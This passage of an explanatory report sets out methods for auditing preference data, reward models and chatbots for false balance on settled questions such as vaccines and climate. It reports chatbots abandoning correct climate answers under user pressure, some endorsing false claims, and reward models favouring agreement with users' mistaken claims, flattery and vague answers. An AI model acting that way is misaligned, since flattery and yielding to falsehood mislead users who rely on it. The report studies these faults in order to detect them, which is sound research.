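The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data (72%). No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, but truthful answers were also chosen more often.

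This approach can only detect features that someone thought to include, and balance was not among the 23. The closest were assertiveness, which GPT-4's instructions linked to a possible lack of nuance, and rigour, which they described as thorough and nuanced. Neither would separate a falsely balanced answer from one that follows the weight of evidence, since both kinds of answer can sound nuanced.

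### Discovering features from the answers

Movva and colleagues designed their method to find features that nobody had listed. It has five steps:

1. **Turn the answers into numbers.** An embedding model converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Subtracting one list from the other represents how the two answers differ, but the individual numbers have no clear meaning.
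2. **Find recurring differences.** A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to summarise each list of differences in 32 numbers and rebuild the original from them. Only about four of the 32 can be non-zero for a typical pair, which encourages each one to represent a single recurring difference, such as lists instead of paragraphs. Its sign shows which answer has more of the feature.
3. **Name the features.** GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values for a feature and writes a short description of what distinguishes the answers.
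4. **Check the names.** A smaller model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. The researchers drop the feature if these marks don't correlate with its values.
5. **Compare the features with the choices.** A logistic regression tests whether a feature predicts the chosen answer, after allowing for the difference in word count:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(a + b × feature + c × difference in length)

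The last step tests one feature at a time, so two overlapping features can both appear to explain the same preference. The results are correlations, and annotators may have been responding to something else that tends to occur with the feature. But as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that predicts choices whether or not it caused them.

On average, the discovered features had about two-thirds of the predictive power of a reward model trained on the same labels. The share was 77% for PRISM, the international dataset of chatbot conversations, but only 30% for HH-RLHF. The features therefore leave most of the HH-RLHF annotators' predictable preferences unexplained.

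Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues, is another way to discover features. A language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that could explain the choices, and the method then groups and tests them. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from each method on five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The latter did at least as well on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and tended to find broader principles, such as answering the question directly. An auditor could reasonably run both, since each found some preferences the other missed.

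### What annotators thought of balance

Movva and colleagues report how an answer's win rate changes when it has more of a feature than its rival, compared with when the rival has more. They shuffled the order of the answers, so these two win rates should be about equally far above and below 50%. A change of +9 points therefore means that answers with the feature won about 54.5% of the time, rather than 59%. These are the results closest to balance:

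| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Approximate win rate with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 | 54.5% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 46% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 | 45% |
| PRISM | Leaves out the arguments of both sides | 0 | 50% |
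| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 43% |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 39.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 54.5% |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 54% |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person and circumstances | +1 | 50.5% |

PRISM provides the best evidence that annotators like balance. Its organisers encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and participants preferred neutral answers to both strong opinions and refusals to give a view. Movva and colleagues conclude that participants wanted the chatbot to respond "with the right amount of balance".

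However, answers that included both sides' arguments, the most direct measure of balance, won no more often than answers that left them out. PRISM's participants may have liked a neutral tone without caring whether the chatbot set out opposing cases. But if they liked two-sided answers partly because they were fuller, the control for length would have removed that part of the preference.

The short descriptions can also mislead. Two other PRISM features have almost the same description, a neutral tone without personal opinions, but one raised the win rate by 5 points and the other lowered it by 8. One of them may mainly pick out answers that avoid the question. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before relying on a description. An auditor who quoted only the +9 would also omit a contrary result.

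The other datasets differ in who made the choices. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Reddit users voted on other people's comments, often in forums where jokes are popular, so their taste for definitive answers may not extend to chatbots. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries and showed them four answers at a time, all from one model instructed to express diverse values.

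### Evidence that annotators penalise hedging

Some earlier research suggests that annotators would be more likely to reject a balanced answer than to favour it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, tested how an answer's assertiveness affects people's judgements of it. Participants who checked answers for factual errors tended to notice fewer when the answers were more assertive. The previous section raised the possibility that annotators mistake balance for accuracy, but these participants mistook confidence for accuracy. An annotator might likewise find B, which says that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism, more accurate than C, which gives both views and no verdict, just because B sounds more confident.

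*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, examined RLHF datasets and found that people were biased against uncertain language. It argues that this bias makes chatbots reluctant to express uncertainty, which encourages users to rely on them too much.

Later work supports the finding that annotators penalise hedging, but only in some datasets. Movva and colleagues found this dislike in HH-RLHF, and their results suggest it in Chatbot Arena and PKU-SafeRLHF too. In Community Alignment, annotators barely cared whether an answer was definitive or depended on circumstances. PRISM's participants disliked responses that expressed uncertainty instead of answering, but they also disliked definitive opinions.

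Hedging also differs from false balance. "The MMR vaccine probably doesn't cause autism" hedges but still favours one side, whereas C confidently describes two opposing views. In HH-RLHF, the disliked answers seem to have been evasive rather than balanced. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, they found a closely related feature for answers that expressed confusion or a lack of knowledge instead of saying anything substantive. Annotators who dislike such answers may also dislike C for not giving a verdict, but they could equally see it as informative. The evidence on hedging makes a strong preference for false balance less likely but doesn't rule it out.

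### Why settled questions remain largely untested

Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, and kept ambiguous ones. They expected correctness to dominate annotators' choices on the removed prompts and doubted that embeddings would capture it. Removing these prompts was sensible for a study of subjective preferences, but the results above therefore provide little evidence about settled questions.

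Some questions about vaccines or climate change may have survived the filter. Even so, the main analysis compared the answers but did not use the prompts, so it estimated only a single average effect of balance. If annotators liked balance on abortion and disliked it on vaccines, that average effect could be zero.

No published study appears to have measured whether annotators in existing datasets favour false balance on settled questions. The closest, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026), tested whether annotators prefer answers that agree with users when the users are wrong. A language model found the claims in each user's messages and sorted them into seven categories, including valid, invalid and contested. It then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging a claim to explicitly endorsing it.

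The grader marked an answer as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. An answer that gives false balance can meet this criterion. In one of the paper's examples, a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks how they do so. A reply that calls the science "complex and still debated" counts as clearly sycophantic, even though it never says the user is right.

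In most pairs, both answers had this fault or neither did. The remaining pairs show which kind annotators chose:

| Dataset | Only the chosen answer had the fault | Only the rejected answer had it | How often annotators chose the faulty answer when only one had the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% of pairs | 8.8% | 55% |
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% |

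The last column is calculated from the other two. A 55% preference is large enough to matter if a developer optimizes heavily against the reward. But this preference can't be attributed to balance, because the faulty answers include open flattery and plain endorsement of false claims, and the comparison doesn't control for length or general quality.

An auditor can distinguish a preference for agreement from a preference for balance by looking at cases where the user is right. If a user says that vaccines don't cause autism, a clear answer agrees with the user and a falsely balanced one doesn't. Annotators who prefer agreement should therefore choose the clear answer, and those who prefer false balance should choose the other. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at valid factual claims, the chosen answer was more often the more agreeable one, by a margin of 14.5 percentage points in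 HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. This fits a preference for agreement, or simply for correct answers, better than a preference for false balance. The evidence is indirect, because the less agreeable answers could have been irrelevant or incomplete instead of balanced.

Prompts from users who are wrong but open to correction are closer to the neutral question "Does the MMR vaccine cause autism?" For these prompts, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 6.7 points in HH-RLHF and 4.1 in Community Alignment, but −3.5 in Chatbot Arena. These figures cover false claims of every kind, including moral ones.

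The paper also reports that, on false factual claims, Community Alignment's American annotators favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points. If all 375 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 17 points. But they come from only 125 choices, each among four answers, so the real uncertainty is greater. On contested factual claims, the same group favoured the less agreeable answer by 4.4 points.

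The grader adds more uncertainty. It matched the majority judgement of three of the paper's authors on 92% of 299 test items, but different graders often disagreed about the preference data. The main one marked 42% of answers as inappropriate agreement, while two others marked 31% and 32%. Cohen's kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. In the earlier example of experts sorting questions, 0.56 was already too low to trust. Still, all three graders rated chosen answers as more agreeable on average in every dataset.

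Sharma and colleagues tested more directly whether people choose the truth on settled questions. They collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other argued convincingly that the user was right. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The test resembles comparing B with D, which says that the vaccine does cause autism, so it shows whether people can recognise a false answer rather than whether they like a balanced one.

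### A regression for false balance

To test for false balance in an existing dataset, an auditor can adapt the regression that Sharma and colleagues used:

log-odds of choosing answer 1 over answer 2 = b1 × balance + b2 × (balance × settled) + b3 × accuracy + b4 × length

- **Balance** is +1 if only answer 1 presents the opposing views as having comparable standing, −1 if only answer 2 does, and 0 otherwise.
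- **Settled** is 1 for a settled question and 0 for any other.
- **Accuracy** is +1 if answer 1 is more accurate, −1 if answer 2 is, and 0 if they are equal.
- **Length** is the difference in length, for example in hundreds of words.

Settled doesn't need its own term because it is the same for both answers. The definition of balance matters more, because a grader who looks for any mention of both sides would treat B and C alike, although only C is falsely balanced.

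The coefficient b1 measures the preference for balance on questions that aren't settled. On settled questions the preference is b1 + b2, which is the figure to test. These invented results show how an auditor could go wrong by looking at b2 alone:

| b1 | b2 | Choose balance on other questions | Choose balance on settled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 50% | 55% |
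| 0.4 | −0.4 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.4 | −0.8 | 60% | 40% |

In the first row, b2 is zero, but annotators still favour false balance on settled questions because they favour balance everywhere. In the last row, they favour balance in general but reject it where the evidence is clear.

The percentages come from the sigmoid function. If two answers are otherwise equal, a coefficient of 0.2 gives the balanced one a win rate of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55%, instead of 50%. The same coefficient would raise an 80% win rate to only 83%. The largest effect Sharma and colleagues found, about six points, corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.24.

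Existing datasets may contain too few relevant pairs to detect an effect this small. For preferences close to 50%, the standard error of the balance coefficient on settled questions is roughly 2 / √n, where n is the number of independent pairs that differ in balance. Suppose 2% of a dataset's 50,000 pairs are about settled questions that people still dispute, and the answers differ in balance in a tenth of those. That leaves 100 useful pairs and a standard error of 0.2. An estimate of 0.2 would then have a 95% interval from about −0.19 to 0.59, which corresponds to annotators preferring the falsely balanced answer between 45% and 64% of the time.

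Grading errors make small effects harder to detect. If the grader mislabels which answer is balanced in a random 15% of pairs, a true 55% preference will look like 53.5%. Detecting it would take about 1,600 pairs instead of 784. An auditor should have people check a sample of the grader's labels, particularly on settled questions.

### Why controlling for accuracy can hide the effect

Annotators may choose a balanced answer because its rival contains mistakes, which is a reason to control for accuracy. On a settled question, however, false balance is itself a kind of inaccuracy. C misleads readers about the evidence even if each of its statements about studies and parents is true, so a careful grader will mark it as less accurate than B.

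Suppose a dataset's only relevant pairs compare answers like B and C, and annotators choose C 55% of the time. In every pair, C is more balanced but less accurate. A regression would fit these choices equally well with a balance coefficient of 0.2 and an accuracy coefficient of zero, or with a balance coefficient of zero and an accuracy coefficient of −0.2, as if annotators slightly disliked accuracy. It could also split the effect between the two. An auditor who looked only at the balance coefficient could therefore miss the annotators' preference for C.

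Adding wrong answers to the data lets the regression separate the two terms, but the balance coefficient then answers a different question. Suppose annotators choose C over B only 30% of the time, and choose B over D 80% of the time. If the grader marks C and D as equally inaccurate, the accuracy coefficient is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. Without the accuracy term, the balance coefficient is ln(0.3 / 0.7), or −0.85. With it, the coefficient becomes −0.85 + 1.39, or +0.54. The positive number means that annotators would choose C over an equally inaccurate answer like D about 63% of the time. It doesn't mean that they prefer false balance to the truth, which they reject 70% of the time in this example. (The rejected option is false balance.)

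One solution is for the grader to check separately whether an answer's individual statements are true and whether its overall verdict matches the evidence. The main regression should control for false statements, because an invented study could affect the annotator's choice whether or not the answer is balanced. It should omit verdict accuracy, because failing to give the right verdict is part of what makes C falsely balanced. A second regression that includes verdict accuracy can help explain the choices, but the main one estimates the preference that a reward model could learn.

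Length raises a similar problem, so the auditor should report the balance coefficient with and without the length term. If including length lowers the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.05, annotators may mostly be choosing longer answers. A reward model would still learn to favour balanced answers in that dataset, but it might not if the accurate answers were equally long.

No choice of controls fully solves these problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) shows that the weight a regression gives to a feature depends on the set of answers as well as on the preferences behind the scores, and notes that preference data alone can't fully identify which features matter for their own sake. An auditor who finds a positive coefficient on settled questions should therefore check it by asking new annotators to compare answers like B and C, matched for length and factual content.

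## Testing the reward model with matched answers

The regression in the previous section estimates what a reward model could learn from annotators' choices. An auditor can test what the model did learn by having it score matched pairs of answers, such as B, which says that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism, and C, which gives both views and no verdict. The scores often differ from what you would expect from the labels.

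### Why clean labels don't guarantee a clean reward model

A reward model starts out as a language model and keeps some of its biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom". Gemma and Llama already differed in this way before any training on preferences.

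The team then trained its own reward models on identical preference data, changing only the base model. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training.

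One-word answers about values are very different from paragraphs about vaccines, so these results don't show that any base model favours false balance. They do suggest that accurate labels might fail to remove such a preference if a base model had one. Only 1,000 of the 50,000 pairs in the previous section's hypothetical dataset were on settled questions that people still dispute.

Preference labels can also teach a reward model to favor a feature that annotators generally don't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used training set. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was labeled the better one 54.4% of the time. But when people compared matched answers that differed mainly in jargon, they chose the jargon-heavy one only 20.9% of the time, while reward models trained on that data chose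 it 47.5% of the time. Jargon in the training data probably came with something people did like, such as expertise. Reward models could learn to favor falsely balanced answers in the same way if those answers tend to be more carefully written than the alternatives.

A reward model can also lack a bias that earlier labels had. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that an older reward model favoured long answers, while several newer ones gave correct answers lower scores for being verbose. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. An attempt to remove false balance could likewise produce a reward model that gives B a lower score for mentioning the parents' suspicion at all.

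### How the matched-pair test works

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They built each pair in four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes an answer to a question.
2. It rewrites the answer to add more of the feature, for example by making it vaguer.
3. It rewrites the new version to take the feature out again.
4. The reward model scores the versions from steps 2 and 3.

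The auditor leaves out the original answer because rewriting introduces other changes, such as smoother phrasing. Comparing the original with a rewrite would mix the effects of those changes with the effect of the feature, whereas both scored versions have been through the same rewriter. This matters because reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues found correlations between style and reward that averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. If different models wrote B and C, the auditor might be measuring a preference for one model's style over the other's.

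The test produces two figures:

skew = pairs where the reward model scores the answer with the feature higher / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs where the reward model and most people choose different answers / all pairs

For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 pairs. They aimed for zero miscalibration and for the reward model's skew to match people's, since people may have good reasons to like a feature. An auditor of false balance needs a second standard on settled questions, because a reward model that copied people perfectly would still be faulty if those people preferred C to B.

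Miscalibration isn't the difference between the two skews. If a reward model scores C higher in 50 of 100 pairs and people choose C only in the other 50, both skews are 50% but miscalibration is 100%.

### Telling an inherited bias from an added one

Suppose a reward model prefers C to B in 62 of 100 pairs. If people prefer C in 61 of the same pairs, the reward model probably inherited the bias from annotators like them. If people prefer C in only 48, the reward model seems to have added the bias. For this comparison to work, the people tested should resemble the annotators who labelled the training data and follow the same instructions.

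With 100 pairs, neither conclusion is secure. If m is the miscalibration, d is the difference between the two skews and N is the number of pairs, then

standard error of d ≈ √((m − d²) / N)

The 14-point difference has a 95% interval of about 2 to 26 points if miscalibration is 40%, and about −1 to 29 points if it is 60%. In the second case, the reward model may have added nothing. The one-point difference is just as uncertain, since the reward model could have added as much as 13 points with miscalibration of 40%. Detecting a true difference of five points would take about 1,250 pairs.

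Skew also ignores how much higher one score is than the other, which can make a faithful reward model look biased. Suppose 51% of all annotators prefer C in 62 of the pairs and 45% prefer it in the other 38. A reward model that reproduced these shares perfectly would score C higher in those 62 pairs. But panels of three people would, on average, produce a majority for C in only 48 pairs, because small panels often reverse narrow majorities. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the reward model had added a bias toward C.

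The auditor can avoid this mistake by using the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each reward gap into a probability, then comparing the average probability with C's share of individual votes. In this example, both figures are about 49%.

### What happened with vague answers

Of the biases in these tests, vagueness is the most similar to false balance. Bharadwaj and colleagues define it as a preference for many non-specific claims over a few specific ones. The four reward models they tested chose the vague answer about 61% of the time, much more often than people did, and disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. Three AI judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also chose vague answers much more often than people did. The judges were most miscalibrated on vagueness and length.

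There is one good reason to expect a similar result for false balance. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training data may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. C is also harder to prove false because it never says which side is right.

But the size of the effect may not carry over. The questions were about research on language technology, and three of the paper's authors judged the answers because the subject needed expertise. Ordinary annotators might like a broad overview more than specialists do, which would shrink the gap. Formatting may also have contributed. In the example the paper prints, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, and the models in the study strongly favoured structured answers. And C is specific about the dispute itself, since it describes particular studies and a particular reason for suspicion.

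### Whether reward models like hedging

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning questions with known answers. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and compared these with direct ones. Their ideal ranking, which matches the one in OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec, places a hedged answer below a direct one when the answer is right and above it when the answer is wrong.

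All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. This counts against the idea that reward models generally favour hedging, and it fits the evidence that annotators in some datasets penalise uncertainty.

It is weaker evidence about C, which isn't hedged. How an answer expresses uncertainty may matter too. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to describe what another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, seemed to reward. Its list of six suspected biases included assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence". The list came from only 50 pairs of answers, but it suggests that a reward model can penalize "I'm not sure" and still reward a caveat that sounds expert.

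Two other results from Fein and colleagues affect how an auditor should write the test:

- **Order within an answer.** When the researchers listed several possible answers in one text, the position of the correct one affected its score. C describes the studies first and the parents second, so the auditor should also test a version with the order reversed.
- **The user's opinion.** When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured agreeing with it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions where they otherwise scored the right answer highest. This is another reason to test asserted myths separately from neutral questions.

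Unlike human judges, a reward model can score A, B, C and D for every question without guessing what the study is about. The auditor can check how often it ranks B above C, and C above D, which says that the vaccine causes autism.

### Searching for biases nobody listed

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used a language model to look for biases without a predefined list. The model read answers with their rewards and proposed features that might explain the scores. Other models then edited answers to add each feature, and the search kept features that raised the reward but led an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate the answer less favorably. The search then generated variations on those features and repeated the process.

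The team applied this method to Skywork-V2-8B, using 20 kinds of prompt. At the time, the model led a major benchmark for reward models. The search produced 17 candidates, and ten of them passed a final test on new prompts. They included triple spaces between words. None of the 17 was false balance. The nearest candidates were an opening promise of "objective analysis without personal or political bias", a sentence on "what would change my view", and praise for a conspiracy theorist's "responsible skepticism". The first two signal fair-mindedness, but an answer can include them and still give a clear verdict.

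Three groups of prompts came close to settled questions. One asked for explanations of scientific concepts, one asked for medical advice, and one came from users who strongly believed a misconception. None of these groups produced a final candidate, which is mild evidence against a large, obvious bias toward false balance in this reward model.

However, the search could easily have missed a smaller one. It discouraged features that need major changes to an answer, and turning B into C means replacing the verdict. It also discarded any feature that the AI judge favored, so if Claude shared the reward model's preference for false balance, the search would have discarded the evidence of that preference.

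An auditor can avoid the first problem by writing the suspected feature by hand. Wang and colleagues did this for invented details in answers about fictitious events. Adding these details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, although the AI judge preferred the altered answer only 15.6% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a 93% chance that the altered answer is chosen. An auditor could test "presents opposing views as having comparable standing" in the same way, with people as the judges.

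### The dispute over truth and political lean

In an earlier study, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether truthful reward models are politically neutral. They trained small reward models on factual statements alone, after removing the little political content they found. The models scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements written by GPT-3.5. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset. Three ordinary reward models, trained on human preferences, also leaned left.

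The lean varied by topic. These figures combine the general lean with the additional lean on each topic, and a negative number means that left-leaning statements scored higher:

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Trained on facts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The two columns use different reward scales, so the figures are comparable only within a column. Ordinary reward models leaned furthest left on climate. The models trained on facts had almost no extra lean on climate, and their lean was strongest on labour unions.

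The evidence may support the left-leaning statement more often on some topics, which would make a truthful model look left-leaning. This fits the ordinary models' scores on climate, but it can't explain why they leaned almost as far left on animal rights, which is mostly a question of values, or why the fact-trained models leaned furthest left on unions.

Fulay and colleagues also considered whether true statements and left-leaning ones share a style of wording. A simple model that tracked short sequences of words reproduced the lean on only one of the four factual datasets, and they did not determine the cause. Christian and colleagues later argued that reward models inherit biases from their base models. This could explain the lean on unions, though their tests measured words about achievement and relationships rather than politics.

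A left lean on climate is also different from false balance, because a reward model that scores an accurate statement about warming far above a denial of it does not treat the two as equals. A developer who saw only the political gap and trained it away could produce a reward model that favours false balance.

A hypothetical test has 100 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement. Eighty pairs are about values and 20 are about settled facts. The accurate statement is left-leaning in 15 of the factual pairs and right-leaning in five. A reward model that splits the value pairs evenly and always prefers the accurate statement will favour the left-leaning statement in 55 pairs. To reach an even 50–50 split, it must either lean right on values or prefer the false, right-leaning statement in five factual pairs.

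Measures of hedging have the same problem. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared how heavily 11 chatbots hedged when arguing for and against positions on 14 topics. Each chatbot hedged more, on average, when arguing against a position, and the average gap across all of them was 0.43 points on a five-point scale. Such a gap may be a fault on a value question, but on the MMR question, a gap of zero would mean that a chatbot argued for a link with autism as confidently as it argued against one. Similarly, the equal approval that Stray and colleagues measured is a reasonable goal only for the value questions they chose.

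Whether reward models appear to lean left depends on how researchers measure it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) had seven reward models score the possible answers to opinion-survey questions, turned the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of different groups of Americans. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Both studies included UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the different results. One possible explanation is that Elle's method favours groups whose members disagree, if a model's scores are also spread across several answers. Neither study shows how reward models treat a balanced answer to a settled question. Testing that requires pairs like B and C.

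### Applying the test to AI judges

AI judges label data for testing reward models as well as for training them. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, used GPT-4o to sort answers to its factual questions into accurate and inaccurate. It then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet check the labels, and dropped around 30% of the items because the two models disagreed. This removes many errors, but the error would remain if both models wrongly labeled C accurate.

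The matched-pair test also works on AI judges if the auditor shows the judge every pair in both orders and counts a pair as a tie when the judge's choice changes with the order. This is necessary because a judge reads both answers together, whereas a reward model scores each one separately, so order doesn't matter. For this reason, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) excludes reward models from the five tests, in a standard set of nine for judges, that change the order of the answers or refer to them by label.

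The auditor should also use the exact prompt that produced the labels. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples in a judge's prompt. When most of them showed the judge accepting an answer, it accepted 86% and 83% of answers on two datasets, which was 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than people did. When most examples showed rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of people's. Examples that praise balanced answers to political questions could similarly lead a judge to favor balanced answers to settled questions, though nobody appears to have tested this.

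Stronger judges can be biased too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases, including assertiveness but not balance, and found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several of them.

If an AI judge labelled the training data, a reward model's taste for C says little about human annotators. The auditor then needs skews for people, the judge and the reward model on the same pairs. These invented results point to different sources:

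| People choose C | AI judge chooses C | Reward model chooses C | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 63% | 62% | The judge introduced the bias, and the reward model learned it |
| 48% | 49% | 62% | The bias came from the base model, or from something that accompanies balance in the training data |
| 61% | 49% | 50% | People favour false balance, but the judge's labels kept it out of the reward model |

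## Checking whether trained chatbots give false balance

A reward model that scores C above B matters only if the chatbot trained against it starts to answer like C, giving both views on the MMR vaccine and no verdict. The few relevant tests found little false balance on settled questions. Other faults were much more common, such as dropping a correct answer when the user objects. An auditor who counts bad answers without sorting them by type could mistake those faults for false balance.

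### Three small chatbots on climate, vaccines and evolution

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Minjong Cheon asked three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The prompts presented the user as neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical without changing the question. Cheon reports 135,000 answers in total, but the paper's breakdown (three models, three topics and 22,500 conditions) multiplies to 202,500.

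The AI judge used a coarse scale, and nearly every answer scored close to the minimum for false balance, whether the user was neutral or sceptical. Cheon therefore also counted phrases that assert the consensus, hedge or present two sides. On climate, strong scepticism from the user roughly tripled the rate of assertive phrases in Llama's answers, from 0.066 to 0.185. The rate rose by 0.054 for Qwen and 0.002 for Mistral. Llama's use of hedging and two-sided phrases did not detectably change.

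For auditing annotators, the answers to neutral users are more useful than the change in answers when users are sceptical, because they show whether a chatbot gives false balance by default. The change shows how far the chatbot follows the user. Both false balance by default and the change under scepticism were low here.

The vaccine results were less reassuring. When a strongly sceptical user asserted a myth, the rate of assertive phrases in Llama's reply rose by 0.133 if the myth was about climate but fell by 0.050 if it was about vaccines. The vaccine correction was weaker but not necessarily two-sided, since an answer can lose an emphatic phrase and still reject the myth. Qwen's statements of fact became more assertive by about the same amount on both topics, so not all chatbots have this problem.

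Llama also became less assertive about climate facts in longer conversations. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate, its assertiveness score fell by 0.38 for statements of fact but rose by 0.50 for corrections of myths. Its average score hardly moved, from 2.63 to 2.54. Cheon used few items in this test and treats the sizes of these changes as rough.

The "wrong reasons" in the title refer to Mistral. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The best classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral, which suggests that Mistral's answers stayed the same because its internal activity barely reflected the user's scepticism. This makes Mistral's consistency with sceptics less impressive, but it doesn't explain the low false-balance scores with neutral users,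 who expressed no scepticism.

The study is limited as evidence about annotators. Its models are small and old by current standards. Phrase counts can miss false balance that uses unexpected wording. For example, C's last sentence, "Each side has reasons, and both deserve a hearing", might not match any listed phrase. Cheon's combined index of false balance adds the rates of hedging and two-sided phrases and subtracts the rate of assertive ones, so it can fall even when the rate of two-sided phrases stays the same. An auditor should report the three rates separately. Cheon also tested only finished chatbots, so the results can't show whether training on preferences raised false balance, lowered it or had no effect.

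### What happens when users push back

A report that UNESCO and University College London published in November 2026, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, found a much bleaker result. Researchers challenged 15 models on climate questions they had answered correctly, first with plain disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with fabricated evidence. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), every model gave way, and some endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

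In the report, roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. That figure is a share of the changed answers, not of all answers. If the loss of accuracy comes from the same test, about a third of the correct answers changed in total, and about a quarter changed at the first objection.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they challenged the models differently. In Cheon's main test, the user expressed doubt before the model had answered and never offered fake evidence. The UNESCO researchers repeatedly attacked an answer the model had already given. Llama's statements of fact did weaken in Cheon's five-turn test, which is closer to the UNESCO method.

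The models did much better without pressure. Global Issues reports that the best ones answered 88–96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly, but only 71–77% of questions about whether evidence supported a claim. Accuracy averaged 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili. Heath links the weaker results to languages with less text online, which is unrelated to balance. An auditor should therefore test the chatbot in the language the annotators used.

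### Why giving way differs from false balance

A chatbot that gives way follows the user. One with a habit of false balance withholds a verdict whatever the user thinks, even from someone who already has the facts right. Asking the MMR question in three ways separates the two, along with a third possibility, that the chatbot has simply learned the wrong answer:

| Fault | Neutral question | User says the vaccine doesn't cause autism | User says it does |
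|---|---|---|---|
| False balance | C | C | C |
| Giving way to the user | B | B | C or D |
| Wrong answer learned | D | D | D |

The column for users who are right applies to the chatbot the same check that helps to separate agreement from balance in preference data.

The top and middle rows overlap when the user is wrong. A chatbot that moves from B to "scientists are still debating this" has produced false balance, but the user's objection caused it, and the more likely source in the preference data is the tendency to favor agreement that Sharma and colleagues found. The auditor should therefore count moves from B to C separately from moves from B to D, which says that the vaccine causes autism. A fall in accuracy, such as the one in the UNESCO report, combines both kinds of move.

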